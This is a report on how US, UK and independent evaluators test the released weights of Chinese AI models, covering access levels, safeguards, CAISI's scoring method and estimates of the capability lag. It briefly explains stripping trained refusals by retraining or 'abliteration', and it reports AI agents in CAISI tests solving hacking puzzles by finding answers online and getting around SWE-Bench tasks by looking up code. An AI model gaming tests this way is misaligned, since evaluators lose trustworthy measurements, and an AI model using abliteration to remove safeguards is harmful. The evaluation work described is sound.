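# What Western evaluators learn from the released weights of Chinese AI models

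## Released weights and the people who test them

A large language model is stored as a very long list of numbers called weights, or parameters. Training adjusts the weights little by little until the model predicts text well, and afterwards they stay fixed. Anyone who has the weights and suitable hardware can run the model. Most leading American developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the models. Several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, have put the weights of many of their strongest models online for anyone to download.

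Outsiders, including officials in Washington or London, can therefore run a Chinese model, question it for weeks, look inside it and alter it without the developer's cooperation or knowledge. DeepSeek's R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, drew the world's attention to the release of weights in January 2025. Observers have speculated ever since that Beijing would force a more closed system, but Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the releases have continued.

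### What a release contains and leaves out

The Straits Times' *As the US ups the stakes on AI* defines an open-weight model as one whose parameters the public can download, and an open-source model as one that also comes with its code and training data. Most Chinese flagship models are only open-weight, even where their makers call them open source.

GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, is a typical case. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers AI hardware, notes that the files carry the MIT licence, which allows almost any use, and are available on two model-sharing sites, the American Hugging Face and the Chinese ModelScope. Several free programs can load and run them. But NVIDIA lists the size, collection method and labelling of the training data as "Undisclosed". Outsiders can therefore observe what GLM-5.2 does and search inside it for the reason, but they cannot look up whether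 a given exam question was in its training text. Moonshot disclosed more about its Kimi K3 model in July 2026. It published a technical report and key parts of the training software along with the weights, according to *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua.

A download also lacks most of what surrounds the model in a commercial product, such as web search, filters and the hidden instructions that a chat app places before each conversation.

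A government institute or a mid-sized company can rent machines large enough to run these models, but most individuals can't. *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, a study by the security firm Irregular of a copy that it ran itself, puts the model at about 750 billion parameters. At the usual 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter, the weights fill 1.5 terabytes. A server with eight Nvidia H200s, a common data-centre chip with 141 gigabytes of memory, holds only about 1.1 terabytes. Kimi K3 is larger, with 2.8 trillion parameters. Its mixture-of-experts design uses only part of the model for each token (a word or piece of a word), which saves computation, but the machine still needs access to all the parameters.

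Quantization reduces the problem by rounding each weight to a lower precision. In an 8-bit format called FP8, GLM-5.2 shrinks to roughly 750 gigabytes and fits on the eight-chip server. Hugging Face's *GLM 5.2 FP8* offers that version separately, with instructions for running it locally. Rounding discards information, and too much of it makes the model worse, so a test result applies to a model at a particular precision. The US government's evaluators chose FP8 for GLM-5.2 because Z.ai seems to serve that version to its customers, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026).

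### Which Chinese developers publish their best models

DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai are known for releasing the weights of their flagship models. Moonshot is a Beijing start-up. Researchers from Tsinghua University in Beijing founded Z.ai in 2019 as Zhipu AI. In January 2026 it became the first large Chinese AI developer to list on a stock exchange, so releasing its weights has not kept investors away.

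Alibaba's position is more mixed. Its Qwen models are among the most downloaded open-weight families, and in July 2026 the company promised to publish the 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen3.8, but it has since kept its newest flagship, Qwen4-Max, closed. In *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, Ding and Anderson discuss that decision alongside a draft Chinese rule of October 2026 that would ban exporting AI tools capable of attacking critical infrastructure. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, has generally published smaller models and kept its strongest ones for its own services.

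Developers that release their models' weights often sell access to the models first. Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on 17 July and planned to release the weights by 27 July, Krywko (2026) reported at the time in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. In between, Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers because demand had outgrown its computing capacity. Z.ai announced a wait of about two weeks for the weights of GLM-5.3. Until the weights are released, outside testers have only the access that paying customers have.

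The released model may also differ from the company's strongest one. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent removed cyber functions from its Hy4 model before releasing it in November 2026, and that Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. A low score on a hacking test could therefore reflect deliberate removal rather than the limits of what the developer's engineers know how to build.

### Six levels of access

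How much outsiders can learn about a model depends on how they reach it. The chat app gives them the least access, because the company controls everything except the question. The developer's API, a paid online interface that lets a customer's software send requests to a model on the developer's servers, gives them more. The customer can usually choose a model version and adjust some settings.

A third-party host is a cloud company that has downloaded an open-weight model and rents out access through its own API. Self-hosting gives testers closer access, since they run the downloaded weights on machines they own or rent. Some developers also publish a base model, which has learned to predict text but has not been trained to follow instructions, hold a conversation or refuse certain requests. DeepSeek published one with V3.1 in 2025. Testers get the closest access by working inside the company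 with its staff's permission.

| Level of access | Repeat a test exactly | Keep test questions secret | Remove the operator's filters | Read internal states | Retrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat app | No; the company can change the model or its hidden instructions at any time | No | No | No | No |
| Developer's API | Roughly, while the same version stays online | No; the questions reach the developer | No | No; at best, probabilities for candidate tokens | Only through a tuning service, if the developer sells one |
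| Third-party host | Roughly; the host picks the precision and software | From the developer, but not from the host | The developer's are absent; the host may add its own | Not as a rule | Only if the host sells it |
| Downloaded weights | Yes, apart from small hardware effects | Yes | Yes; none come with the files | Yes | Yes |
| Weights plus base model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, before and after the developer's tuning | Yes, from either version |
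| Inside the company | Yes, on unreleased versions too | Only if the company agrees | With the company's consent | With the company's consent | With the company's consent |

The largest step in the table is from the third row to the fourth. A model picks each token partly at random, and the operator of an API can switch versions, lower the precision or rewrite the hidden instructions without telling anyone. A tester with a saved copy of the weights controls all of these, and a critic can rerun the same test on the same file years later. CAISI warns that tests run through Z.ai's or DeepSeek's API, or through other hosts, could give different results from its own, especially on security and safeguards.

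Test questions need to stay secret because a model trained on them will look better than it is. Max Fenkell, head of policy at the data company Scale AI, says in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* that models adapt to widely distributed tests, so a government needs questions that no model has been trained on. A tester who sends such questions to a developer's API reveals them to the developer and must trust it not to train on them. Some questions, such as those about pathogens, are also sensitive in themselves.

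Reading internal states means recording the numbers that the model computes between question and answer. Researchers call studies that do this white-box and studies that use only the answers black-box. A base model is useful for comparison. If it answers a question freely and the tuned version refuses, the refusal probably came from the tuning.

Evaluators who work inside a company can see things that no download contains, such as training data, logs and unreleased models, but they depend on the company's goodwill. CAISI needed permission from American companies to measure the full abilities of several of their models, because it used special versions with the filters switched off, which the public cannot get. It could examine the Chinese model GLM-5.2 closely without permission because the weights are public.

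### Two kinds of safeguard

A model may refuse to help a user make a nerve agent because its developer trained it, on many examples, to decline such requests. This is a model-level safeguard. It is stored in the weights, so anyone who downloads them gets it too. The company that runs the service may also use a second program to read the question or the draft answer and block it, or may flag the account for a human to review. These are system-level safeguards, which run on the company's servers and are not included in the download.

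Testing DeepSeek through its API measures the model together with the systems around it, while testing its weights measures only the model. The API test suits someone deciding whether to let staff use the app, and the weights test suits someone worried about a criminal group running its own copy. CAISI adds no filters when it tests the safeguards of Chinese models, because a self-hosted copy would have none.

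Anyone who has the weights can also remove the model-level safeguard. They can, for example, briefly retrain the model on examples of compliance, or use a method known as abliteration, which involves finding the pattern of internal activity that accompanies refusals and editing the weights so that the pattern no longer arises. An open-weight model's measured refusal rate therefore indicates only the minimum ease of misuse, because it describes the model as the developer shipped it, used by someone who only types prompts.

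Dong Yinpeng, chief scientist of the Chinese evaluation company Fangcun AI, argues that training alone cannot keep an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks through software tools) within bounds, and that someone must monitor it while it works (*Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety*, in the state newspaper Global Times). Whoever runs a self-hosted model is responsible for that monitoring.

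### The evaluators

The US government's evaluator is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Department of Commerce. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" (Tom's Hardware, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). Its DeepSeek and GLM-5.2 evaluations carry the name CAISI.

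Its work on Chinese models has an explicit political origin. In the AI Action Plan of July 2025, which is available in full text as AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the White House asked CAISI to study Chinese frontier models for "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship" and to publish evaluations "as appropriate". It also gave the centre a part in gathering intelligence on foreign AI projects. The current mandate, in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is much wider than censorship. It covers:

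- the capabilities of American and adversary systems, and the state of international competition
- the adoption of foreign systems
- security vulnerabilities and foreign influence, including backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input sets off
- unclassified tests for risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons

American developers take part in CAISI's testing voluntarily. Under the same mandate, the centre is to help ensure US dominance of international standards. When it published its DeepSeek evaluation in September 2025, Lutnick called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted" in the announcement, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. This doesn't make the measurements wrong, but it is a good reason to want someone else to repeat them. The public weights allow that, though outsiders can't use CAISI's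 unpublished test questions.

The centre's future is uncertain. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported in November 2026 that the centre had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research and had a budget of $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials told AP anonymously that the White House had asked staff to report informally to one of its offices.

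CAISI's British counterpart is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The government set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in 2025. Its task is to give ministers a scientific understanding of serious risks from advanced AI, with an emphasis on security: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, crime, and systems that escape human control. It cannot compel a company to submit a model. It has run Kimi K3 in its own test environment and has carried out joint assessments with CAISI. Unlike CAISI's, its brief does not include ranking the United States against China.

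Outside government, Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, collects data on AI models and combines many test scores into one index of capability. METR, a non-profit in California, measures the length of the tasks an AI system can complete, based on how long they would take a skilled person. Artificial Analysis ranks models for business customers. These groups don't answer to any ministry, and they have less money and less access to classified expertise on weapons than government evaluators. They make some of their measurements through an API and base some of their rankings on scores that developers report themselves.

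## US government tests of Chinese models' capability

CAISI published four broad evaluations of Chinese models between September 2025 and July 2026. The first covered three DeepSeek models, and the others covered Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. In each evaluation, the best Chinese model trailed the best American ones by a margin that depended heavily on the kind of task. CAISI explained its method most fully in the appendix to the GLM-5.2 report, which it finished on 8 July 2026 and NIST (2026) released on 17 July.

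### How CAISI runs a test

CAISI downloads the weights of a Chinese model from Hugging Face and loads them onto cloud servers it controls. For GLM-5.2, CAISI used machines with Nvidia H200, B200 and B300 chips and sent no questions to Z.ai, DeepSeek or any third-party host. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, CAISI also used local copies in its 2025 tests of DeepSeek.

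CAISI queries the closed American models through cloud APIs. In the capability tests for the GLM-5.2 report, those models were unfiltered versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview. Every model, Chinese or American, still had the refusals that its developer had trained into the weights.

A model's answers also depend on settings, such as how much randomness is used in choosing each token and how long the model may reason before it answers. CAISI uses the developer's recommended values and sets reasoning to the maximum. For GLM-5.2's mathematics tests, it also used a prompt from Z.ai to request an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score. Without that prompt, scores were 5 to 10% lower.

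CAISI then checks its set-up by rerunning tests for which the developer has published scores. If its copy does as well as the developer claims, the servers and settings work, and rounding to FP8 has not seriously reduced performance. For GLM-5.2, it reproduced Z.ai's results on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and on AIME 2026, a mathematics competition. For V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) reproduced only DeepSeek's GPQA-Diamond result. Both tests consist of short questions with short answers, so a match is weak evidence that the set-up gets a model's best performance on a long programming or hacking task.

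For those long tasks, a model needs a scaffold, a program that passes the model's commands to a computer and returns the results. CAISI gives every model the same simple scaffold, ReAct, in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting. ReAct comes with Inspect, UK AISI's free testing software.

Every model also gets the same budget, so that none can score higher just by working longer. CAISI measures the budget in weighted tokens. A token that the model writes counts in full, a token of new input counts 25%, and a token of repeated input counts 2%. Repeated input adds up because an agent typically sends its whole conversation back to the model at every step. An agent that writes 200,000 tokens, reads 1 million tokens of new input and rereads 19 million would use 200,000 + 250,000 + 380,000 = 830,000 weighted tokens. The limit per task is 1 million weighted tokens on two of the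 harder benchmarks and 500,000 on SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of real bugs from open-source software.

CAISI uses its own benchmarks as well as public ones. The most important for the Chinese models is PortBench, which CAISI has not published. The model must rewrite a command-line tool, a program that people operate by typing commands, in another programming language. Its score is the highest percentage of hidden test cases that the new version passes. Keeping the benchmark private guards against contamination, the presence of test questions in the training data.

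That protection is stronger for the Chinese models, which CAISI hosts itself, than for the American ones. CAISI sends the American models the same tasks through cloud services and must rely on the operators not to keep the tasks for training. PortBench is therefore more likely to leak into an American company's training data than a Chinese company's.

### From many scores to one scale

CAISI uses item response theory (IRT), a method from educational testing, to combine scores from nine benchmarks and estimate how far apart models are overall, even if they did not all take the same tests. Examiners use IRT to estimate both the ability of students and the difficulty of questions from the same table of right and wrong answers. CAISI treats AI models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions.

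Each model has an ability θ and each task has a difficulty δ. The model solves the task with probability

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

If ability equals difficulty, the probability of success is one half. The probability approaches 1 as ability rises above difficulty and 0 as ability falls below it. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit the observed successes and failures. For the overall chart in the GLM-5.2 report, CAISI fitted results from 35 models across 15 benchmarks, including older models and tests from earlier rounds.

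Under this formula, the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) are e^(θ − δ). If two models attempt the same task, the difficulty δ cancels out and the ratio of their odds is e^(θ₁ − θ₂), so one number describes the gap between them on every task. CAISI rescales ability so that a 400-point gap means a tenfold difference in odds.

In the V4 Pro evaluation, DeepSeek's model scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260. The 460-point gap means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are 10^(460/400), or about 14, times those of V4 Pro. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time (odds of 14 to 1). On a harder task that V4 Pro solves one time in ten, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 61% of the time, and on an easier one that V4 Pro solves nine times in ten, it should almost never fail.

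CAISI gives a margin of 28 points either way for both scores. If the two errors are independent, the true ratio is probably between about 11 and 18. The ratio applies to tasks of one fixed difficulty. Averages over a whole benchmark give smaller ratios, partly because they include tasks that both models solve and tasks that neither can. For example, GPT-5.5 solved 71% of one hacking benchmark and V4 Pro solved 32%, an odds ratio of about five.

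The method assumes that a model has a single ability, which fits the data only loosely. V4 Pro is almost level with GPT-5.5 in competition mathematics and far behind it in hacking. The 460 points combine these results, so the figure depends on how much each field counts. In the V4 Pro evaluation, CAISI gave equal weight to five fields: hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Giving mathematics more weight would have put V4 Pro closer to the American models. For GLM-5.2, CAISI fitted a separate scale for hacking alone.

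To convert a difference in points into months, CAISI plots each model's score against its release date and looks for the American model that had reached the same level earlier. It also draws a straight trend line through each country's frontier models, meaning those that beat every earlier model from that country. The lines start with OpenAI's o1, the first frontier model that reasoned at length before answering.

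### The four reports

The first report, in September 2025, compared DeepSeek's R1, its update R1-0528 and the newer V3.1 with four American models: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. NIST announced results on 19 benchmarks, including private ones CAISI had built with universities and other federal agencies. V3.1 was the best of the three DeepSeek models, but the best American model beat it on almost every test. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks.

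A later table shows that the gap varied widely by test. Opus 4 solved 67% of CVE-Bench, a test of exploiting known software vulnerabilities, while V3.1 solved 37%. On Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, GPT-5 solved 74% and V3.1 40%. But on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge, Opus 4 scored 90% and V3.1 89%.

That table comes from CAISI's evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released on 6 November 2025 and CAISI reported on in December. CAISI judged it the most capable Chinese model at its release, but only modestly better than V3.1. The improvement was modest on some benchmarks and larger on others. Kimi K2 Thinking solved 50.5% of CVE-Bench, nearly 14 points more than V3.1, but it gained less than two points on SWE-Bench Verified, and both models solved 40% of Cybench. On one mathematics test it scored 93%, compared with 92% for GPT-5.

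Kimi K2 Thinking beat gpt-oss, an American open-weight model, on seven of the eight tests. CAISI concluded that the release had advanced the open-weight frontier but that the model trailed GPT-5 and Opus 4 on multi-step hacking and programming tasks. It also saw a sign of depth in the Chinese industry, because a company other than DeepSeek had taken the lead.

DeepSeek regained the lead among Chinese models in the spring. CAISI tested V4 Pro in April 2026 and published the results on 1 May, putting the model about eight months behind the American frontier. This was the first of the four reports to give the lag in months in its headline finding. V4 Pro scored 800 points, about level with GPT-5 and well below GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 (999).

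CAISI's report on GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on 16 June, followed in July. CAISI called it "probably the most capable open-weight AI model" at that time. It rated the model as similar to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, in overall ability, and to Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, in hacking. By release date, GLM-5.2 was therefore about six months behind the US models overall and four months behind in hacking.

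The new hacking evidence came partly from ExploitBench, a public benchmark by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University. It uses 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each vulnerability, the model must build the most powerful attack it can, and its score is the share of 16 milestones it reaches, from crashing the program to running code of its choice. GLM-5.2 scored 21%, Opus 4.8 38%, GPT-5.5 41% and Mythos Preview 57%. Trained refusals are unlikely to explain GLM-5.2's lower score, since it never refused on the ten of these tasks that CAISI used to test its safeguards.

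GLM-5.2 seems to be the last Chinese model to have received a full evaluation. In mid-August 2026, the newest evaluation of a Chinese model on NIST's AI news page was a joint assessment of Kimi K3 with UK AISI. It covered only hacking and based its overall score on a single benchmark. In November, AP reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

### Where the developers' scores and CAISI's part ways

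Developers choose which benchmarks to report when they announce a model. According to DeepSeek's technical report, V4 Pro was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. CAISI's tests put it level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. The difference came mostly from three benchmarks that DeepSeek had left out: PortBench, ARC-AGI-2 and CTF-Archive-Diamond.

ARC-AGI-2 consists of abstract puzzles. CAISI used an unpublished version, which the ARC Prize Foundation calls semi-private because a few outside companies may have seen the questions. CTF-Archive-Diamond is a public set of 285 difficult challenges that CAISI selected from a hacking course platform at Arizona State University. In each challenge, a model must break into a program to retrieve a hidden string of text.

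The scores below, in per cent, come from CAISI's reports on V4 Pro and GLM-5.2.

| Benchmark | Questions | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing bugs) | Public | 74 | 75 | 79 | 81 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs) | Private | 44 | 42 | 60 | 78 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | Public | 32, partly estimated | 39 | 46 | 71 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | Semi-private | 46 | Not reported | 63 | 79 |
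| FrontierScience (science problems) | Public | 74 | 75 | 72 | 79 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | Public | 90 | 91 | 91 | 96 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Public | 97 | 99 | 92 | 100 |

The two Chinese models match or beat Opus 4.6 on the public science and mathematics tests but trail it by 16 points or more on PortBench. The contrast is sharpest between the two software tests, where V4 Pro is 7 points behind GPT-5.5 at fixing public bugs and 34 points behind at rewriting programs it has never seen.

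Z.ai and CAISI also disagreed about GLM-5.2's coding ability. Z.ai placed it between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding, but on PortBench it found the model well below the older Opus 4.6. GLM-5.2 also scored two points below V4 Pro on that benchmark, a difference well within the error of either score.

Two explanations fit these numbers. Chinese developers may have trained, deliberately or not, on public test questions or very similar material, which would inflate their SWE-Bench Verified scores. Or the two benchmarks measure different skills, and the Chinese models are weaker at the longer job of rebuilding a whole program. The scores alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. The developers' training data would help, but V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 were released without it. The hacking results give some support to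 the second explanation, because the Chinese models also fall far behind on public tests of long, difficult attacks, where training on test material should have helped them. Under either explanation, the private scores are a better guide than the public ones for someone deciding whether to rely on the models for new work.

### Cost

CAISI's finding on cost reversed within eight months. In September 2025, NIST announced that one American model cost 35% less on average than the best DeepSeek model for similar performance across 13 benchmarks. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* identifies the American model as GPT-5 mini. In May 2026, CAISI found DeepSeek's V4 Pro cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

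CAISI calculated these figures from the tasks that both models solved, using the prices the developers charge for their own APIs. V4 Pro cost $1.74 per million tokens of new input and $3.48 per million tokens of output, and GPT-5.4 mini cost $0.75 and $4.50. For input already stored from an earlier step, DeepSeek charged 1.45 cents per million tokens, about a fifth of OpenAI's price. This lowers V4 Pro's cost in long agent sessions, which reread the same text many times. A company that runs its own copy of V4 Pro pays for chips and electricity instead, so CAISI's comparison does not measure its costs.

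CAISI's choice of GPT-5.4 mini as the only reference is open to question, because one small OpenAI model represents little of the American market. CAISI excluded American models that did significantly worse than V4 Pro on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. Its 749 points are statistically indistinguishable from V4 Pro's 800, so the two are a fair match in ability.

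The rule doesn't obviously favour either side. Excluding more expensive American models removed the comparisons where V4 Pro's price advantage would have been largest. Excluding models that did badly on public benchmarks may have helped DeepSeek, because V4 Pro does best on those benchmarks, and a cheaper American model might have kept up with it on PortBench. CAISI also left PortBench out of the cost comparison because its method could not yet handle partial scores, and ARC-AGI-2 because the GPT-5.4 mini run had technical problems. It counted only tasks that both models solved, although customers pay for failed attempts too.

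A later commercial test found a much larger price advantage for DeepSeek, though not for Chinese models in general. A Security, an Israeli company, ran its system of four cooperating hacking agents on each of seven models and had the agents search purpose-built web applications for planted vulnerabilities. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash cost $0.81 per confirmed finding, while the closed American models cost between $9.54 and $31.85. Z.ai's GLM 5.3 cost $10.49, slightly more than the cheapest closed model. These figures cover only the four agents, and a full scan would cost more.

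### Objections to the method

Nobody outside CAISI can rerun PortBench. Its tasks may be badly chosen, or may happen to suit the way American models write code, and outsiders can't check. CAISI said in May 2026 that it would publish a detailed description, but outsiders would need the tasks themselves to look for these problems. Publishing the tasks would let developers train on them, so a test that prevents this can't be fully open.

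Two facts partly answer doubts about CAISI's comparison. CAISI fixed its list of benchmarks for V4 Pro in advance, so it did not pick tests after seeing which ones DeepSeek failed. Much of its case also does not depend on PortBench. The ARC-AGI-2 puzzles were written by the ARC Prize Foundation, which is not a government body. CTF-Archive-Diamond and ExploitBench are public, so anyone with the weights and enough computing power can check the Chinese models' scores on them. V4 Pro's 32% on CTF-Archive-Diamond is the weakest part of this evidence, because CAISI ran only part of that benchmark and estimated the rest with the IRT model. GLM-5.2 scored 39% on the same benchmark, still 32 points behind GPT-5.5. Without PortBench, the results would still support a gap in hacking and abstract reasoning, but not a large gap in software engineering, because the gap on SWE-Bench Verified is small.

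Giving every model the same budget and scaffold may also make a model look weaker than it is, because developers train models to work with particular tools and skilled users adapt the scaffold to the model. CAISI acknowledges that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', and attributes this to differences in prompts, scaffolding and budgets. Small changes do affect the results, as Z.ai's mathematics prompt shows. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 scores 21% in CAISI's July report but 24% in UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), dated two weeks later, with no explanation for the difference.

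The A Security test suggests how much a scaffold could matter. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the planted vulnerabilities in every run and GLM 5.3 found 86%, and both matched or beat all five models from Google, xAI and OpenAI. The test applications were new, so no model had trained on them. But A Security was testing its own product, included no Anthropic model, and used newer Chinese models than CAISI did. The test is also easier than ExploitBench, and finding a planted flaw in a medium-sized web application does not show that an agent can take over a browser.

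CAISI replies that a shared set-up treats all models alike. American models also score lower with a plain scaffold, and the comparison holds as long as they lose about as many points as the Chinese models do. That is plausible, but nobody has shown it for these models. CAISI also gives each model the same number of tokens, not the same amount of money, and someone running a cheap model could afford to let it work longer or try again. For a fixed sum, the gap on long tasks may therefore be smaller than it appears on CAISI's scale. CAISI's numbers are best read as what each model does with ordinary effort, and an expert may be able to get much better results.

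The political objection is that an American agency is judging America's rivals. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says that CAISI "likely has its own political agenda", and the presentation of the first report gave grounds for the suspicion. In NIST's announcement, Commerce Secretary Lutnick said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". Republican Representative Darin LaHood of Illinois told Axios that he hoped the findings would build support for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices.

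An agency that wanted to please Washington would have reasons to give Chinese models high scores as well as low ones, because models that perform nearly as well as American ones make a better case for new restrictions than weak ones do. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report that listed "near-frontier performance" among the reasons American companies adopt Chinese models, and warned that the risks were growing as the models became more capable.

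CAISI has also published results unfavorable to American models, such as V4 Pro's lower cost. When it reviewed the records that agents left during its tests, it found three cases in which GPT-5 had solved a Cybench hacking puzzle by finding the answer online, and one in which OpenAI's o3 had. It found none for DeepSeek's R1 or R1-0528. The review also describes agents getting around SWE-Bench Verified tasks by looking up code, since the benchmark's bugs come from public software. The Cybench cases are too few to explain the gap between GPT-5 and DeepSeek, but they would have inflated the American score, and an agency that cared only about the ranking could have chosen not to report them.

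Other laboratories can also check CAISI's results because the weights are public. If CAISI had crippled its copy of V4 Pro, DeepSeek or any other laboratory could run the released weights on the same public tests and publish better scores.

### Eight months or two

The size of the lag has become a policy question. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in a September 2026 essay that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as their lead over China allows. If he is right, it matters a great deal whether the lag is eight months or two. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the policy institute GovAI, asked people in Washington who wanted a bigger lead how far ahead would be far enough. Qian writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that nobody had a clear answer, and that people went on saying China was catching up while evaluations over the previous year consistently showed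 Chinese models behind.

Most of the uncertainty in CAISI's eight-month estimate comes from the choice of tests. The American frontier rose from about 800 points, the level of GPT-5, to GPT-5.5's 1260 in roughly eight months, or nearly 60 points a month. At that pace, the 28-point margin of error on V4 Pro's score equals about half a month, whereas replacing CAISI's benchmarks with DeepSeek's moves the estimate by six months. The estimate is therefore precise only if one accepts CAISI's mix of tasks. CAISI has the better claim to a representative mix, because it chose its tests in advance, while DeepSeek chose what to report about its own product. But CAISI's equal weighting of five fields is a convention, and another reasonable weighting could easily shift the estimate by a month or more.

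The estimated lag also jumps with each release. GLM-5.2 came out within two months of CAISI's test of V4 Pro, and by the same calculation it was about six months behind, two months less than V4 Pro. The difference reflects when the two companies released their models and when the American models they matched came out, rather than two months of catching up by Chinese engineers between April and June. An average lag over several models is therefore more reliable than the figure for any one of them.

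Whether the lag is growing is disputed. The Decoder read CAISI's chart as showing a widening gap, but contrasted it with Artificial Analysis's index, where the gap has stayed roughly constant. CAISI itself states only that the American frontier tends to lead by about eight months, and makes no claim about whether that lead is changing. Its trend lines are based on a handful of frontier models from each country, counting only models since o1, so a single strong Chinese release could noticeably change the slope of the Chinese line.

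UK AISI also tested the hacking ability of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, using its own narrow cyber tasks and simulated networks that a model must attack from end to end. It found a shorter lag than the 6 to 10 months it had measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. This agrees with CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 had reached the hacking level of a four-month-old American model. The two institutes work together and share some tools, so their results are not fully independent, but they suggest that the lag in hacking had shrunk by mid-2026.

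## Independent measurements of the capability gap

CAISI's estimate of about eight months is in the upper part of the published range. Groups outside the US government have put the lag of the best open-weight models, most of which are now Chinese, at three to ten months. Because these groups tested many of the same models, much of the spread comes from which tests they chose and how they counted months.

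### Secret questions and trusted hosts

METR, a California non-profit, usually tests American models in partnership with their developers. Its *Evaluation reports* list runs from March 2023 to November 2025, and only three entries are labelled "No company involvement". They cover DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and a June 2025 batch of DeepSeek and Qwen models.

METR keeps most of its tasks private. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that testing an open-weight model on them requires a cloud host that runs the model stably and correctly and promises not to store the requests or answers (zero data retention). The Chinese developer then never receives the tasks. METR still has to trust the host, but a company that hosts other developers' models usually has less use for test questions than the developer of the model being tested.

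Epoch AI takes the same precaution with FrontierMath, its set of unpublished math problems. UK AISI also avoided the Chinese developers' own services in the hacking tests described below. If a developer offers a model only through its own API, an evaluator with secret questions must either reveal them to the developer or leave the model out.

It is hard to tell whether any Chinese model has gone untested because no acceptable host was available. METR added Kimi K2 Thinking to its tracker on 19 November 2025. By May 2026 it had added eight newer American models and no newer Chinese ones, although DeepSeek V4 Pro had come out in April. But METR attributes missing entries in general to its limited capacity, and it had no results for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7 either.

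### What METR measured

METR expresses a model's ability as a time horizon, the length of task that the model completes in half its attempts. METR times skilled professionals on most of the tasks, then has the model try every task six times. It fits an S-shaped curve to the results, showing how the model's chance of success falls as the human time rises. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. A 30-minute horizon therefore refers to tasks that take professionals about 30 minutes, and the model may finish them much faster.

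METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025) estimates DeepSeek-V3's time horizon. METR found the model good at programming and answering questions but weak at acting on its own. The model's results also depended heavily on the scaffold.

In METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025), R1 scored slightly above OpenAI's o1-preview on 76 tasks, mostly hacking, AI research and general software work. That put it at about the level of the frontier in September 2024. On RE-Bench, a separate set of AI research tasks, R1 barely improved on V3. It was about level with GPT-4o and below every other frontier model.

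METR concluded that open-weight models were on a par with the best models of seven months earlier. The figure depends partly on the date from which the gap is measured. R1 came out in January 2025, only four months after the American models it matched on general tasks, but METR seems to have counted back from March, when it published its report.

### The same weights on different hosts

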